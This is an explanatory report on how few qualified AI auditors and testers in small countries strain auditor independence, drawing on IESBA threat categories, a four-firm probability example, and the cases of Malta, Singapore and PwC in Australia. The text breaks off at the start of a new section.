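# Auditor independence when few qualified AI assessors serve a small national market

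## What auditor independence is, and how a small market strains it

Auditor independence is an auditor's freedom from ties and pressures that could bias its conclusions. The idea comes from company accounting, where shareholders who cannot inspect the books themselves rely on an outside firm to do it. It now matters for artificial intelligence too. Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to sort patients, and governments have begun to require or encourage outside checks on such systems. An AI assessor is a person or firm that examines an AI system, or the controls around it, and reports a conclusion to others. In a large country, it may be possible to find an assessor with no connection to the organisation being examined. In a small country, a handful of firms may do all the work. They help the government write its AI rules, advise deployers (organisations that use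 AI in their own work, such as banks), and then audit those same deployers.

### The three parties to an audit

The auditee is the organisation whose system, controls or accounts the auditor examines. The third party is everyone outside the auditee who relies on the report, such as investors, a regulator, or an applicant whom a bank has refused. According to *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), an engagement meets the international framework for assurance only if at least one intended user of the report is someone other than the party responsible for the information. A bank that hires a consultant to test its scoring model and keeps the result to itself has bought advice rather than assurance. The consultant's independence matters much less in that case because no outsider relies on the result.

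Assurance is an independent conclusion, based on evidence and stated criteria, that people other than the auditee can rely on. Criteria are the benchmarks for the judgement. For a loan model, one criterion might be the largest acceptable gap between the error rates for men and for women. Which criteria to use depends on who will read the report. According to ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, an auditor who cannot name the report's users must still be able to identify a typical one, or it may be unable to tell whether the criteria suit their purpose. The bank's board may care most about whether the model predicts defaults, and a report that satisfies the board may contain nothing that helps a refused applicant judge whether the model treated her fairly.

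Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern history of auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. By the 1980s, clients also expected auditors to identify business risks and advise management on its processes. Auditors were therefore combining checking with advising long before AI audits, and some of the professional services firms that now sell AI audits developed while doing both. Mökander also describes a tension that no rule removes: an audit presupposes that the auditor is independent of the auditee, yet audits work best when the two cooperate. An AI assessor needs the model, the data and hours of staff time, which often only the auditee can supply.

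Outside readers of an audit are in a weak position because they usually have no say in choosing the auditor or setting the scope of its work. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Independence of mind and in appearance

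The most developed definitions come from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an international code of ethics for the profession. The code's 2025 edition divides independence into two parts. An auditor has independence of mind when it can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise its professional judgement. It has independence in appearance when there are no facts so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the firm had lost its integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

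This imaginary outsider is better informed than the public. They need not be an accountant, but they understand the work and weigh every relevant fact that the auditor knows or ought to know. The test is therefore stricter than a test of reputation, since an auditor can fail it because of a secret consulting contract that nobody discovers. It is also more lenient, since auditors cannot fail it because of a baseless rumour.

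Auditors need to be independent in appearance as well as in mind because nobody can observe a state of mind. *Exploring The IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), states that "independence of mind is not enough". A firm might audit its own earlier work honestly, but readers could not tell its report from that of a firm that had gone easy on itself. Even honest auditors can be biased. IESBA warns of unconscious bias, including the tendency to give more weight to information that supports an existing belief, and a firm that has advised a client to do something presumably believes the advice was good.

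However, rules about appearance exclude firms because of their ties, including some firms that would have done honest and competent work. This loss is trivial when dozens of other firms are available, but it may not be when there are only three.

### Five threats, with AI examples

In its code, IESBA sorts threats to an auditor's independence into five categories. One situation can fall under several of them, and IESBA tells accountants to consider the combined effect.

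A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest may improperly influence the auditor's judgement. Many AI assessor organisations are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes them as vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose products they evaluate. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises a similar concern about recent American schemes, under which developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. The interest can also lie in future sales, because an auditor that hopes to sell a client other services has a reason to avoid displeasing it. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator, has warned audit firms against overhyping their AI tools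 to sell clients additional services.

Self-review means auditing something that one's own firm designed, advised on or wrote. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an AI developer that hires a firm to evaluate safety controls the firm helped design. Desai runs an assessment company and so has a commercial stake in stricter standards, but IESBA gives almost the same example, in which a firm designs, runs or upgrades a client's IT systems or controls and then gives assurance on a statement about them. The threat arises from colleagues' work as well as one's own, so assigning the audit to someone else in the firm does not by itself remove it.

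An advocacy threat exists when a firm promotes a client's position so far that it compromises its own objectivity. Suppose an assessor argues before a regulator that a hospital's triage software is low-risk. If the assessor later audits the hospital, it may have to decide whether the hospital's classification, which it has already defended to the regulator, is correct.

Familiarity weakens an auditor's independence gradually, and it is hard to say when the problem began. After a long or close relationship, an auditor may become too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. An assessor that has tested the same recruitment tool every year for eight years knows the engineers by first name, and one of its former staff may now lead their team. When the engineers explain that an odd result is a quirk of the data, the assessor is inclined to believe them because they have usually been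 right before.

The last category, intimidation, covers actual or perceived pressure that deters an auditor from acting objectively. Desai imagines an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in an advanced AI model, and a developer who disputes the finding or pushes for a narrower scope. A developer could also use the threat of withdrawing access to put pressure on an auditor. In a discussion attached to *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a commenter from Redwood, an AI safety research group, wrote that being "blackballed" by AI developers would be a nuisance but would not threaten the group's existence, because it depends little on official relationships with them. It could threaten the existence of an assessor that relies on those relationships for its income.

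A small market has mixed effects on a deployer's ability to intimidate its assessor. A deployer with few other assessors to turn to cannot easily threaten to leave, but if it does leave, the assessor may lose a quarter of its income.

When a threat is too great, the IESBA code gives the accountant three options: remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. If a firm also sells advice to an assurance client, the safeguards might include separate staff for the two jobs, or a review by someone who took no part in the advice. If no safeguard is enough, the firm must change the advisory service, drop it, or end the assurance engagement. A firm with six AI specialists will struggle to staff two separate teams and find an uninvolved reviewer. If the firm declines, that works for the auditee only if another qualified firm can take the work.

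The code governs professional accountants, but many AI assessors are engineers, lawyers or social scientists. The UK is trying to fill that gap with a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance. In June 2026, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, listed the voluntary code among the things a new consortium would develop. *One year on*, from the technology trade association techUK, describes the work as still under way.

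### One firm in three roles

The overlaps in a small AI market come mostly from three kinds of work: helping to draft the rules, advising deployers on how to follow them, and auditing deployers against them. One firm can do any two of these, and the resulting conflicts differ quite a lot depending on which two.

The accountants' code deals directly with firms that advise and audit the same deployer, where the main threat is self-review. Suppose a firm told a bank that removing postcodes from its loan model would eliminate indirect discrimination. If the firm later audits the model, it has to check whether other data, such as the applicant's school or phone contract, now stand in for the postcode. If they do, the firm must tell the bank that the advice it sold them failed. Self-interest is also a threat if the firm earns more from the advice than from the audit, and familiarity is a threat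 if the two jobs bring the same people together year after year.

A firm that drafts audit rules and then audits under them faces a looser kind of self-review threat, because it wrote the criteria even though it did not build the auditee's system. If the rules require tests for differences by sex and age but not disability, and the firm finds harm to disabled applicants, it has also found a gap in its own rules. The firm faces a self-interest threat too, since it can write the rules to require a test that it sells. Unlike an advisory contract, which ties the firm to one deployer, drafting the rules affects the firm's independence in every audit it does under them.

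Whether helping to draft the rules should disqualify a firm from auditing under them is debatable. The drafter probably knows better than anyone what the wording means, ministers or legislators normally have the final say on the text, and a firm that was one of forty committee members wrote little of it. The case for exclusion is far stronger where a single firm wrote the rules, which is more likely when a small government has nobody else to ask.

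When a firm both drafts rules and advises deployers, the threats are self-interest and advocacy. Complicated or vague rules increase demand for its advice, and it may draft rules to suit its paying clients. This can do damage before any audit takes place, because it distorts the criteria that even a wholly independent auditor will later apply.

A firm in all three roles could write the fairness test, advise the bank on passing it and certify that the bank has passed. The refused applicant would see a rule, a compliance programme and an audit report, but each might rest on the same firm's judgement, which nobody else had checked.

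### How scarce assessors are

Published figures initially suggest that AI assurance providers are plentiful. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists more than 524 companies in the British market, employing an estimated 12,500 people. Their gross value added, a measure of their contribution to the economy, was about £1.01 billion in 2024.

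DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the market study behind these numbers, divides the 524 firms into 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists in AI assurance and 33 "in-house adopters". Almost half therefore make AI or adopt it themselves. Most of the specialists are small or very small, and an earlier government study found just 17 of them in 2023. The 2025 roadmap gives a much lower total, an estimated 161 assurance firms based in the UK, and describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the market. Neither document estimates how many firms could competently audit, say, a bank's loan model as outsiders, but the number must be far lower than 524.

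What suppliers sell also affects their independence. DSIT found two main groups of products. One is advice, training and help with procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing AI systems. The study does not report how many firms sell both, but advice is clearly a large part of what is sold as assurance.

Skills are also scarce. An assessor may need to know machine learning, law and governance, and British providers told DSIT that they struggle to find people with the full range. Buyers cannot easily tell good assessors from bad ones. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but as of the 2025 roadmap none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national body that checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial.

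DSIT estimates that the UK has a bigger AI assurance market, relative to the size of its economy, than the United States, Germany or France. A country of about 700,000 people, roughly a hundredth of the UK's population, would in proportion have five suppliers of all kinds, one or two of the firms in the lower count, and less than one specialist. This scaling is crude, because expertise clusters in big cities, which leaves small countries with fewer suppliers, while a small financial centre might attract more than its share.

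Poverty makes qualified assessors even scarcer. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. It was written for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Dias concludes that the necessary skills, scarce enough in rich countries, are "far rarer" in developing ones. Training costs too much for many people, and those who acquire the skills often emigrate for better pay. According to one interviewee, certification bodies lack the money and staff to take on AI. Public budgets are also small. India initially allocated roughly $2 million to AI trust and safety and Brazil roughly $7 million, compared with $65 million for the UK's AI safety institute in 2025. Demand is weak too, and one interviewee said that the companies carrying out AI assurance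 are mainly those with foreign clients.

Dias documents a lack of money and training, but twenty interviews cannot measure a shortage, and India and Brazil are large countries. A rich country of half a million people may not have that problem, but it may not generate enough work to keep many specialist firms in business, however well it trains its people. A small developing country faces both the lack of money and training and the risk of too little work.

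Dias accepts that governments can play a vital part, but finds that many public agencies in developing countries lack the resources and expertise to do all the auditing themselves, "which makes private assurance essential". The credibility of private assessors depends on their independence, but independent assessors are hardest to find in these countries.

### A market of four firms

A simple example shows how quickly a deployer can run out of independent auditors. In it, four qualified firms serve a country. The number is invented, though Malta has kept a register for a small market of this general kind. Each firm has a 0.5 probability of a disqualifying tie to any given deployer, independent of the other firms' ties. A tie might be a recent advisory contract, a shared owner, or a former partner who now runs the deployer's AI team. I assumed 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy, and nobody has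 measured the real rate.

Four coins, one for each firm, can fall in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally likely ways. In one of these, every firm has a tie, so the deployer has no eligible auditor. In four, exactly one firm has no tie. The chance that a deployer has at most one eligible auditor is (1 + 4)/16, or about 31%. For *n* firms, the chance is (*n* + 1)/2ⁿ.

If the country bars the firm that drafted the rules, three firms remain and the chance rises to (1 + 3)/8, or 50%. If it also requires rotation, a duty to change auditors after a set number of years, and the deployer's previous auditor is one of those three, two firms remain and the chance rises to (1 + 2)/4, or 75%.

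| Situation | Firms left | No eligible auditor | At most one eligible auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-firm market | 4 | 1/16 = 6% | 5/16 = 31% |
| Drafter of the rules barred | 3 | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Drafter and previous auditor barred | 2 | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Twenty-firm market | 20 | 1/1,048,576 = 0.0001% | 21/1,048,576 = 0.002% |

If no auditor is eligible, a deployer cannot comply unless someone relaxes a rule. If only one is eligible, the deployer can comply but cannot compare prices or skills, and a regulator who wants a second opinion has no other domestic firm without ties to the deployer to ask.

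The twenty-firm row shows why rules that work in a big country can fail in a small one. Barring the drafter in the twenty-firm market raises a deployer's chance of having at most one eligible auditor from 0.002% to 0.004%, a negligible change. The same rule in the four-firm market raises it from 31% to 50%. The problem remains if the chance of a tie is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The three small-market figures then fall to 8%, 22% and 51%, so with both bars in place about half of all deployers still have at most one eligible firm.

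The weakest assumption is that the ties are independent of one another. Real ties are correlated, because a large bank buys advice from every firm and a village clinic buys none. Suppose half the deployers are large, with a 0.8 chance of a tie to each firm, and half are small, with a 0.2 chance. The average is still 0.5, but the share of deployers with at most one eligible auditor in the four-firm market rises from 31% to 42%. Among large deployers, whose systems are likely to affect the most people, it is 82%. In the twenty-firm market, the overall share rises from 0.002% to about 3.5%.

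Correlation can also help. If every deployer splits its advisory work between exactly two of the four firms and never approaches the others, it always has two eligible auditors, and the 31% drops to zero. But if the drafter is barred, half of these deployers have only one. With four firms, the client lists would show which pattern a country has.

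## How Malta and Singapore built a supply of AI assessors

Malta has a little over half a million people and Singapore about six million. Both governments have tried to build a supply of AI assessors through schemes that are voluntary for AI deployers. Malta opened a state register of technology auditors under laws it passed in 2018, and a year later set out to extend its certification scheme to AI. Singapore began in 2025 by introducing testing firms to companies that wanted an AI application tested, and accredited its first testers in October 2026.

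### Malta's register of systems auditors

Malta's register of auditors came out of a campaign to attract blockchain companies. On 4 July 2018 Parliament enacted three laws. One created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). Another allowed the MDIA to register auditors and certify "innovative technology arrangements", which at first meant mostly blockchain platforms and the programs that run on them. The third, the Virtual Financial Assets Act, regulated crypto-assets, with the Malta Financial Services Authority as lead regulator instead of the MDIA.

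MDIA's *Systems Auditors Guidelines* (2018), a draft opened to public comment for two weeks that September, set out who could register as a "systems auditor" and what the work involved. In a Type 1 audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the owner has described the system fairly and designed suitable controls for it. A Type 2 audit also covers whether the controls worked over a period. For example, if a company is meant to close the accounts of staff who leave, the auditor in a Type 1 audit would check that it has a sound procedure for this. In a Type 2 audit, the auditor would also compare the list of leavers with the list of open accounts.

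Auditors had to follow ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on non-financial information, and give "reasonable assurance", the higher of the standard's two levels. This means the auditor must gather enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, but does not guarantee that the system has no faults.

The entry requirements were demanding for a small country. MDIA expected each auditor to have at least two experts, whom it tested and interviewed. Between them, the experts needed a degree-level qualification in computing or information security, a professional certificate in IT audit or security, experience of audits under a recognised standard, and two years' recent work with the technology in question. MDIA also required €1 million of professional insurance.

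Other provisions made it easier to find qualified people. An auditor could subcontract its experts rather than employ them. Firms from elsewhere in the European Union or the wider European Economic Area could register if they appointed a local agent and were owned and controlled by citizens of those countries. MDIA could also relax the experience requirement for technology so new that few people had worked with it.

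The law created demand for these auditors by requiring systems audits of crypto-asset companies. According to The Malta Independent's *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (2019), an announcement from the accounting firm BDO, the audits became mandatory on 1 November 2018 for companies seeking a licence under the Virtual Financial Assets Act. They were voluntary for everyone else because MDIA certification was optional.

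KPMG and BDO announced their registrations in May 2019. MDIA later certified a fifth auditor, Fact Technologies, joining PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), KPMG, BDO Technology Advisory and STIS Group, and advertised "the choice of five certified Systems Auditors". PwC, KPMG and BDO belong to international accounting networks, which helps a small country because a local office can borrow specialists from abroad. KPMG planned to do this, according to The Malta Independent's *KPMG appointed Systems Auditor by the MDIA* (2019). The same announcement lists advice on virtual financial assets, company set-up and tax among the team's services, so Malta had recruited some of its auditors from firms that already advised the companies they might audit.

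### The independence rules and BDO's two licences

The September 2018 draft requires the auditor and its experts to be independent of the auditee. An auditor "shall be deemed to have a conflict of interest" if, in the preceding 12 months, it provided the auditee with consultancy, help with the application process, systems implementation, bookkeeping, accounting or internal audit. The same applies if the work was done by an affiliated company, or by an employee, expert or subcontractor who will work on the audit. MDIA issued its guidelines that November, after the consultation, so details of the wording may have changed before the first auditors registered.

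The inclusion of affiliates matters because a consultancy could otherwise move its auditors into a separate company and keep auditing its consulting clients. But computer systems often stay in use for much longer than twelve months. A firm that designed a client's access controls in January 2019 could audit the same unchanged design in February 2020, and would still be reviewing its own work.

The draft also does little about work that the auditor hopes to win later. For a one-off audit, the auditor must be independent only until it issues the report. It could sell the auditee a consulting project the following week, and might have been thinking about that project while writing its conclusions. For repeat audits, the requirement lasts until either side ends the relationship or the auditor issues the last report, whichever is later.

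MDIA relied heavily on the auditor's own declaration. On appointment, the auditor had to confirm in writing that it and its experts had no conflicts of interest, and MDIA could immediately remove an auditor from its register for failing to report one. MDIA also received each audit report and could inspect the auditor's working papers. Still, the auditee could choose any registered auditor and hired it on commercial terms.

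BDO said in May 2019 that it was the only firm in Malta licensed both as a systems auditor and as an agent under the Virtual Financial Assets Act. Its chief executive in Malta said that this put the firm in a "truly unique position". A company that wanted to issue crypto-assets or sell services in them applied through such an agent, which advised it on the requirements and submitted its papers to the financial regulator. The company also needed a systems audit. One part of BDO could therefore help prepare an application while another part audited the technology behind it.

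BDO was allowed to hold both, but under the draft guidelines, using both for the same client within twelve months would have been a conflict. The guidelines list helping with an application as a conflicting service, and the rule would have applied even though BDO Technology Advisory, the subsidiary that held the audit registration, was a separate company. Nothing in the announcement suggests that BDO did both jobs for one client.

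However, a client-by-client rule cannot deal with every problem in a group of five. An agent that may not audit its own clients has to send them to another auditor, which is a competitor and possible trading partner. If two firms each advised companies that the other audited, each would have a reason to go easy on the other's clients. No evidence has emerged that Maltese firms did this, but the rule would not have caught it, because neither firm would have audited a company it advised.

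### Adding AI to the scheme

In October 2019 MDIA published its *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* for consultation, and called the planned voluntary scheme the "world's first national AI certification programme". Its broad definition of AI included neural networks, expert systems and much else, so a bank's loan model or a hospital's triage software could have qualified.

An applicant would first write a "blueprint" describing the system's purpose, training data, limitations and likely failures. MDIA would check the blueprint and the people behind the system and, if satisfied, issue a letter of intent. The applicant would then hire a registered systems auditor. The audit could start once MDIA had confirmed that the auditor was competent to examine that particular system. MDIA would use the auditor's opinion in deciding whether to grant a two-year certificate.

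A system that had run for less than six months had a Type 1 audit first, then a Type 2 audit after six months of use. A system with a longer record went straight to Type 2. In both cases, the owner needed a new Type 2 audit every year. MDIA's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019) kept the requirement for reasonable assurance. Each certified system also needed a registered technical administrator, a person or firm able to step in if the system broke the law or caused users a loss. Malta, already short of qualified auditors, therefore needed a second kind of specialist as well.

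The auditor would check the system partly against the blueprint, which the applicant had written. MDIA limited the applicant's freedom to choose easy criteria by adding its own standards and requiring compliance with Malta's Ethical AI Framework, although applicants could justify exceptions. Applicants also had to explain how they had considered fairness and bias. Someone refused a loan would depend heavily on that explanation being specific, because an auditor can test a promise to keep the gap between men's and women's error rates under two percentage points but can hardly test a general promise to be fair.

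The AI guidelines state only that the applicant and auditor "would also need to consider independence", and refer to separate guidelines for the details. They also advise applicants to identify an auditor before applying. This was practical, since perhaps one or two of the five firms would know the relevant kind of AI, but it encouraged the two sides to start talking while the applicant was still writing its blueprint. If the auditor answered a few questions about the draft, that could count as assisting with the application, which the 2018 rules treated as a conflict.

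### From five auditors to one

Registrations lasted two years, so those granted in 2019 came up for renewal in 2021. BDO Malta later announced that it was the only business from the first wave whose registration MDIA had reconfirmed. In June 2026 and again on 1 November 2026, MDIA's public register, *System Auditors*, listed only one auditor, RNG Labs International. None of the original five, including BDO, was still on it.

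The register gives no reason for the departures, but a lack of work is a plausible one. A registered auditor had to keep its insurance, experts and training up to date even without clients, and no AI deployer was required to hire an auditor. Testing that explanation would require the number of certificates that MDIA issued to AI systems, but MDIA's *Recognitions*, an overview of what the authority registers and certifies, does not give that number. The auditors may have run out of AI clients or never had any. They may also have run out of crypto-asset work, or decided that advice paid better.

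Whatever the cause, the fall from five auditors to one removes nearly all of the choice that MDIA had advertised. If each auditor has a 50% chance of a tie to the client, as assumed in the four-firm example, the chance that none is eligible rises from about 3% with five auditors to 50% with one. A foreign firm could still register, but a company that needs an audit this year would have to find one willing to apply, take the test and be interviewed for what might be a single job.

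MDIA has since opened other routes. It runs a technology sandbox, where developers can align new products with recognised standards early on, and a framework with graded levels of technological assurance. MDIA's *Technical Expert Natural Person* (2025) lets individuals qualify through expertise in fields such as data and cybersecurity, or through experience of auditing to standards such as ISAE 3000. This could bring in a university researcher or a bank's security specialist who would never set up an audit firm. It would also bring in people with other jobs, and in a small country they may well work for a deployer or one of its suppliers.

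### Who wrote Malta's rules

The Maltese record is good evidence that firms combined advice with auditing, but it does not show that any of them also wrote the rules. MDIA issued the 2018 and 2019 guidelines in its own name, and their introductions credit no outside consultancy. The introductions attribute the Ethical AI Framework to the Malta.AI Taskforce without listing its members. No document discussed here connects PwC, KPMG, BDO, STIS Group or Fact Technologies with drafting the three laws or the AI strategy.

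Prospective auditors could influence the rules openly, because MDIA invited comments on its draft from anyone interested. The firms that hoped to register had the most at stake in the twelve-month bar. A firm that argues for a shorter bar in a public consultation has less power than one that drafts the clause, because officials can compare its argument with others. But in a country with few experts, most of the comments may come from the firms that the rules will govern.

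### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

Singapore began with a pilot rather than a register. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the state's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to find out how to test generative AI applications that businesses were using. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places, but that count includes both deployers and testers, so it does not show how many of the 16 testers were foreign.

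The pilot's only rule on independence was that the tester had to be "an organisation different from the one that has built and/or deployed the application". This excluded a company's own staff but allowed testing by a firm that had advised the company on the same application a month earlier, which would have been a conflict under Malta's 2018 draft.

The foundation's main report and 17 case studies suggest why testers and deployers had to work closely together. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmark datasets, except to look for harmful content in public-facing applications. They mostly needed test data made for the particular use, because general questions cannot show whether a hospital's chatbot gives the right dose. Human experts reviewed many of the results, and participants warned that AI models used as judges also needed checking. A tester who relies on the deployer to define a good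 answer is poorly placed to dispute that definition later.

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the foundation tries to match deployers with testers and charges nothing for its guidance or introductions. The testing firm always runs the tests itself and may charge the deployer. The foundation notes that testers may use the sandbox to "drive commercial outcomes", particularly if they have already done a test for free. In 2025 the foundation and IMDA were working towards giving deployers money to cover part of the tester's fee, with testing in Singapore as one condition.

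A free first test is good for a deployer that does not yet know whether testing is worth buying. But because the tester's reward is the next contract, it has a reason to please the deployer, unless the deployer values frank criticism.

Confidentiality reduces this pressure but makes the results less useful to outsiders. Only the deployer and tester see the results unless one of them asks to share them with a regulator and the regulator agrees. Participants publish limited details of the application and the test methods, and a deployer can keep regulators out of the exercise. The sandbox issues no certificate, and without an outside reader most of this work is closer to advice than assurance. A deployer that pays for a private test has less reason to want a flattering result than one that must show the report to a regulator. But it can advertise that an independent firm tested its chatbot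 without disclosing what the firm found.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies. It names the testers in the latest 13 projects. Eight firms did the work, but three of them accounted for eight of the projects. Knovel Engineering and AIDX did three each, and Vulcan did two. Some of the other firms did specialised jobs, such as Guardrails AI's test of a chatbot that helps junior doctors at Changi General Hospital look up treatment guidelines. Thirteen projects are too few to establish how concentrated the market is, but they show how a country with more than a dozen testers could end up relying on a few.

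### Accrediting the testers

Pilot participants, including testers, had asked for accreditation. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Miguel Fernandes of the testing firm Resaro argued that formal accreditation could help ensure a common standard of assessment. The foundation announced a scheme in May 2026. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), buyers had trouble identifying capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified tester, and technical testers were in short supply.

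On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*). Accreditation lasts one year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has shown competence (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). Fewer than five of the firms may therefore be able to test, say, a medical chatbot.

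The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the launch, gives the criteria for accreditation. The foundation checks a firm's technical skill against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It also considers the firm's track record, finances, capacity and commitment to doing business in Singapore, and whether the firm can do what it advertises. Applicants pay no fee. None of the published criteria concerns the firm's ties to the companies it tests, and the foundation's *News* mentions no such check in its notice of the launch. At the May event, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let testers prove that "there is independence", but the published criteria would let them prove competence, not independence. The financial check may help indirectly, because a firm with healthy finances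 can better afford to lose a client.

The programme also advertises to testers the chance to contribute to standards for AI testing, and the foundation uses testing guidelines to decide which firms to accredit. Companies that sell AI agents have an interest in tests their agents can pass, and IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel, a telecommunications company, on its October 2026 starter kit for agents.

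The testers' conflict of interest is weaker than that of a firm that drafts the rules alone, because IMDA decides what goes into the kit and more than 20 organisations can object. Testers also learned from the pilot and sandbox which tests work, so guidance written without consulting them would probably be worse. The risk is greatest on subjects where only one or two firms have experience, because the others may not know enough to object.

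Singapore also wants its testing methods used abroad. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI systems and for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The proposal builds on the starter kit and the sandbox, and is meant to make test results reproducible and comparable. If the standard is adopted, Singaporean deployers could more easily use foreign testers with no local ties, because readers in Singapore would understand their reports. Testers in other countries would also be following a standard based on methods that a small group of firms helped to develop.

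### Demand, supply and independence compared

| | Malta | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Compulsory audits for crypto-asset licences, voluntary certification for AI | Voluntary tests, with free introductions and planned subsidies |
| Who chooses the assessor | The auditee, from a register | The deployer and tester, after the foundation introduces them |
| Who pays | The auditee | The deployer, unless the tester works for free |
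| Foreign assessors | Firms from the EU or European Economic Area, with a local agent | Welcome in the sandbox, but accreditation requires a commitment to business in Singapore |
| Who sees the results | The auditee and MDIA | The deployer and tester, unless they agree to share them |
| Published rule on ties | No advice to the auditee in the previous 12 months (2018 draft) | The tester must not have built or deployed the application (2025 pilot) |
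| Registered or accredited in late 2026 | 1 | 5 |

Malta's stricter independence rules are unlikely to be the reason it now has fewer assessors. They stopped a firm from auditing its recent clients but let it audit everyone else. With plenty of AI work, five competing firms could have audited one another's clients. The bigger problem was probably that Malta set up a supply of auditors before there was much demand for AI audits. Singapore has tried to create supply and demand together by pairing each tester with a deployer that has a real application. Its economy is also many times larger than Malta's, and it started in 2025, when far more businesses were using AI.

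Malta has about twice as many assessors per person as Singapore, with one for roughly half a million people against one for every 1.2 million. For a deployer with a conflict of interest, however, the total number of assessors matters, because it needs a different one. If a deployer has taken advice from Malta's only auditor, it has no other to hire, while a Singaporean deployer with a tie to one accredited tester has up to four others.

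In both countries, the body that approves assessors must also promote the industry. MDIA's chief executive called the first registrations a milestone for Malta as "the blockchain island", and the AI Verify Foundation aims to support a viable market for AI assurance. Combining the two jobs saves scarce staff, and in Singapore the same organisation could use what it learned from the sandbox to design the accreditation test. But a body that promotes the industry has reason to welcome a growing list of approved firms and may be reluctant to shorten it, which makes it badly placed to tell one of five firms that it has too many ties to its clients.

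Singapore has five accredited testers, the same number that Malta had at its peak. Malta's first group shrank when its registrations came up for renewal after two years. Singapore's first accreditations expire in October 2027, and the renewals will show how many of the five found enough work to stay.

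## Firms that helped write rules and sold advice on them in Australia and the EU

In Malta and Singapore, firms could sell both advice and audits, but there is no evidence that a private firm wrote the rules. The Australian Treasury and the European Commission, however, brought firms with a commercial interest into rule-making. In Australia, partners at PwC, one of the "Big Four" accounting networks along with Deloitte, EY and KPMG, advised on laws against multinational tax avoidance while PwC advised multinationals on their tax. A breach of confidence was proven in that case. In the EU, the Commission hired consultancies with AI businesses to help draft a code for AI developers, and a complaint about a conflict of interest is unresolved.

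A firm that helps write rules and sells services under them can do three kinds of harm. It may shape the rules to suit itself or its clients, leak the rules or their start date to win clients before its competitors can, or later audit against its own text. An email can prove a leak, and anyone can spot a firm auditing against its own text if the government publishes the names of drafters and auditors. Shaping is the hardest to prove, because a firm that proposes a compulsory test may sell that test and also sincerely believe in it.

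### A tax adviser in the Treasury's confidence

In 2013 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, began a project to stop multinationals from shifting profits to places with low taxes. The Australian Treasury set up a group of outside experts from accounting firms, law firms, company tax departments and the Australian Taxation Office to advise on the project and on Australia's own laws. Two PwC Australia partners, Peter Collins and Michael Bersten, attended the group's first meeting on 28 November 2013, according to the firm's own *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023).

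Members had to promise not to pass on what they learned unless they had approval. Collins signed confidentiality agreements on 11 December 2013, 15 April 2016 and 19 February 2018, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), the first parliamentary report on the leak. By 2015 he was also the national leader of PwC's international tax services.

The most important law under discussion was the Multinational Anti-Avoidance Law, mainly intended to make large technology companies restructure so that they paid more tax in Australia. Companies that failed to restructure risked back taxes, interest and penalties of up to 100%. Many would want tax advice before the law took effect, and a firm that was sure of the timetable could be the first to sell it.

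The conflict of interest was public. On 10 April 2015, Collins and Tom Seymour, then head of PwC's tax and legal practice, gave evidence to a Senate inquiry into corporate tax avoidance. Collins told senators that advising clients "would involve pointing out planning opportunities". Seymour said he would be "shocked and hugely disappointed" if anyone at the firm was breaking the law. That month, Collins emailed colleagues that the government was considering a tax on diverted profits like the UK's. Newspapers had already speculated about such a tax, but Collins had just attended the confidential meetings.

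### From the Treasury's meetings to PwC's clients

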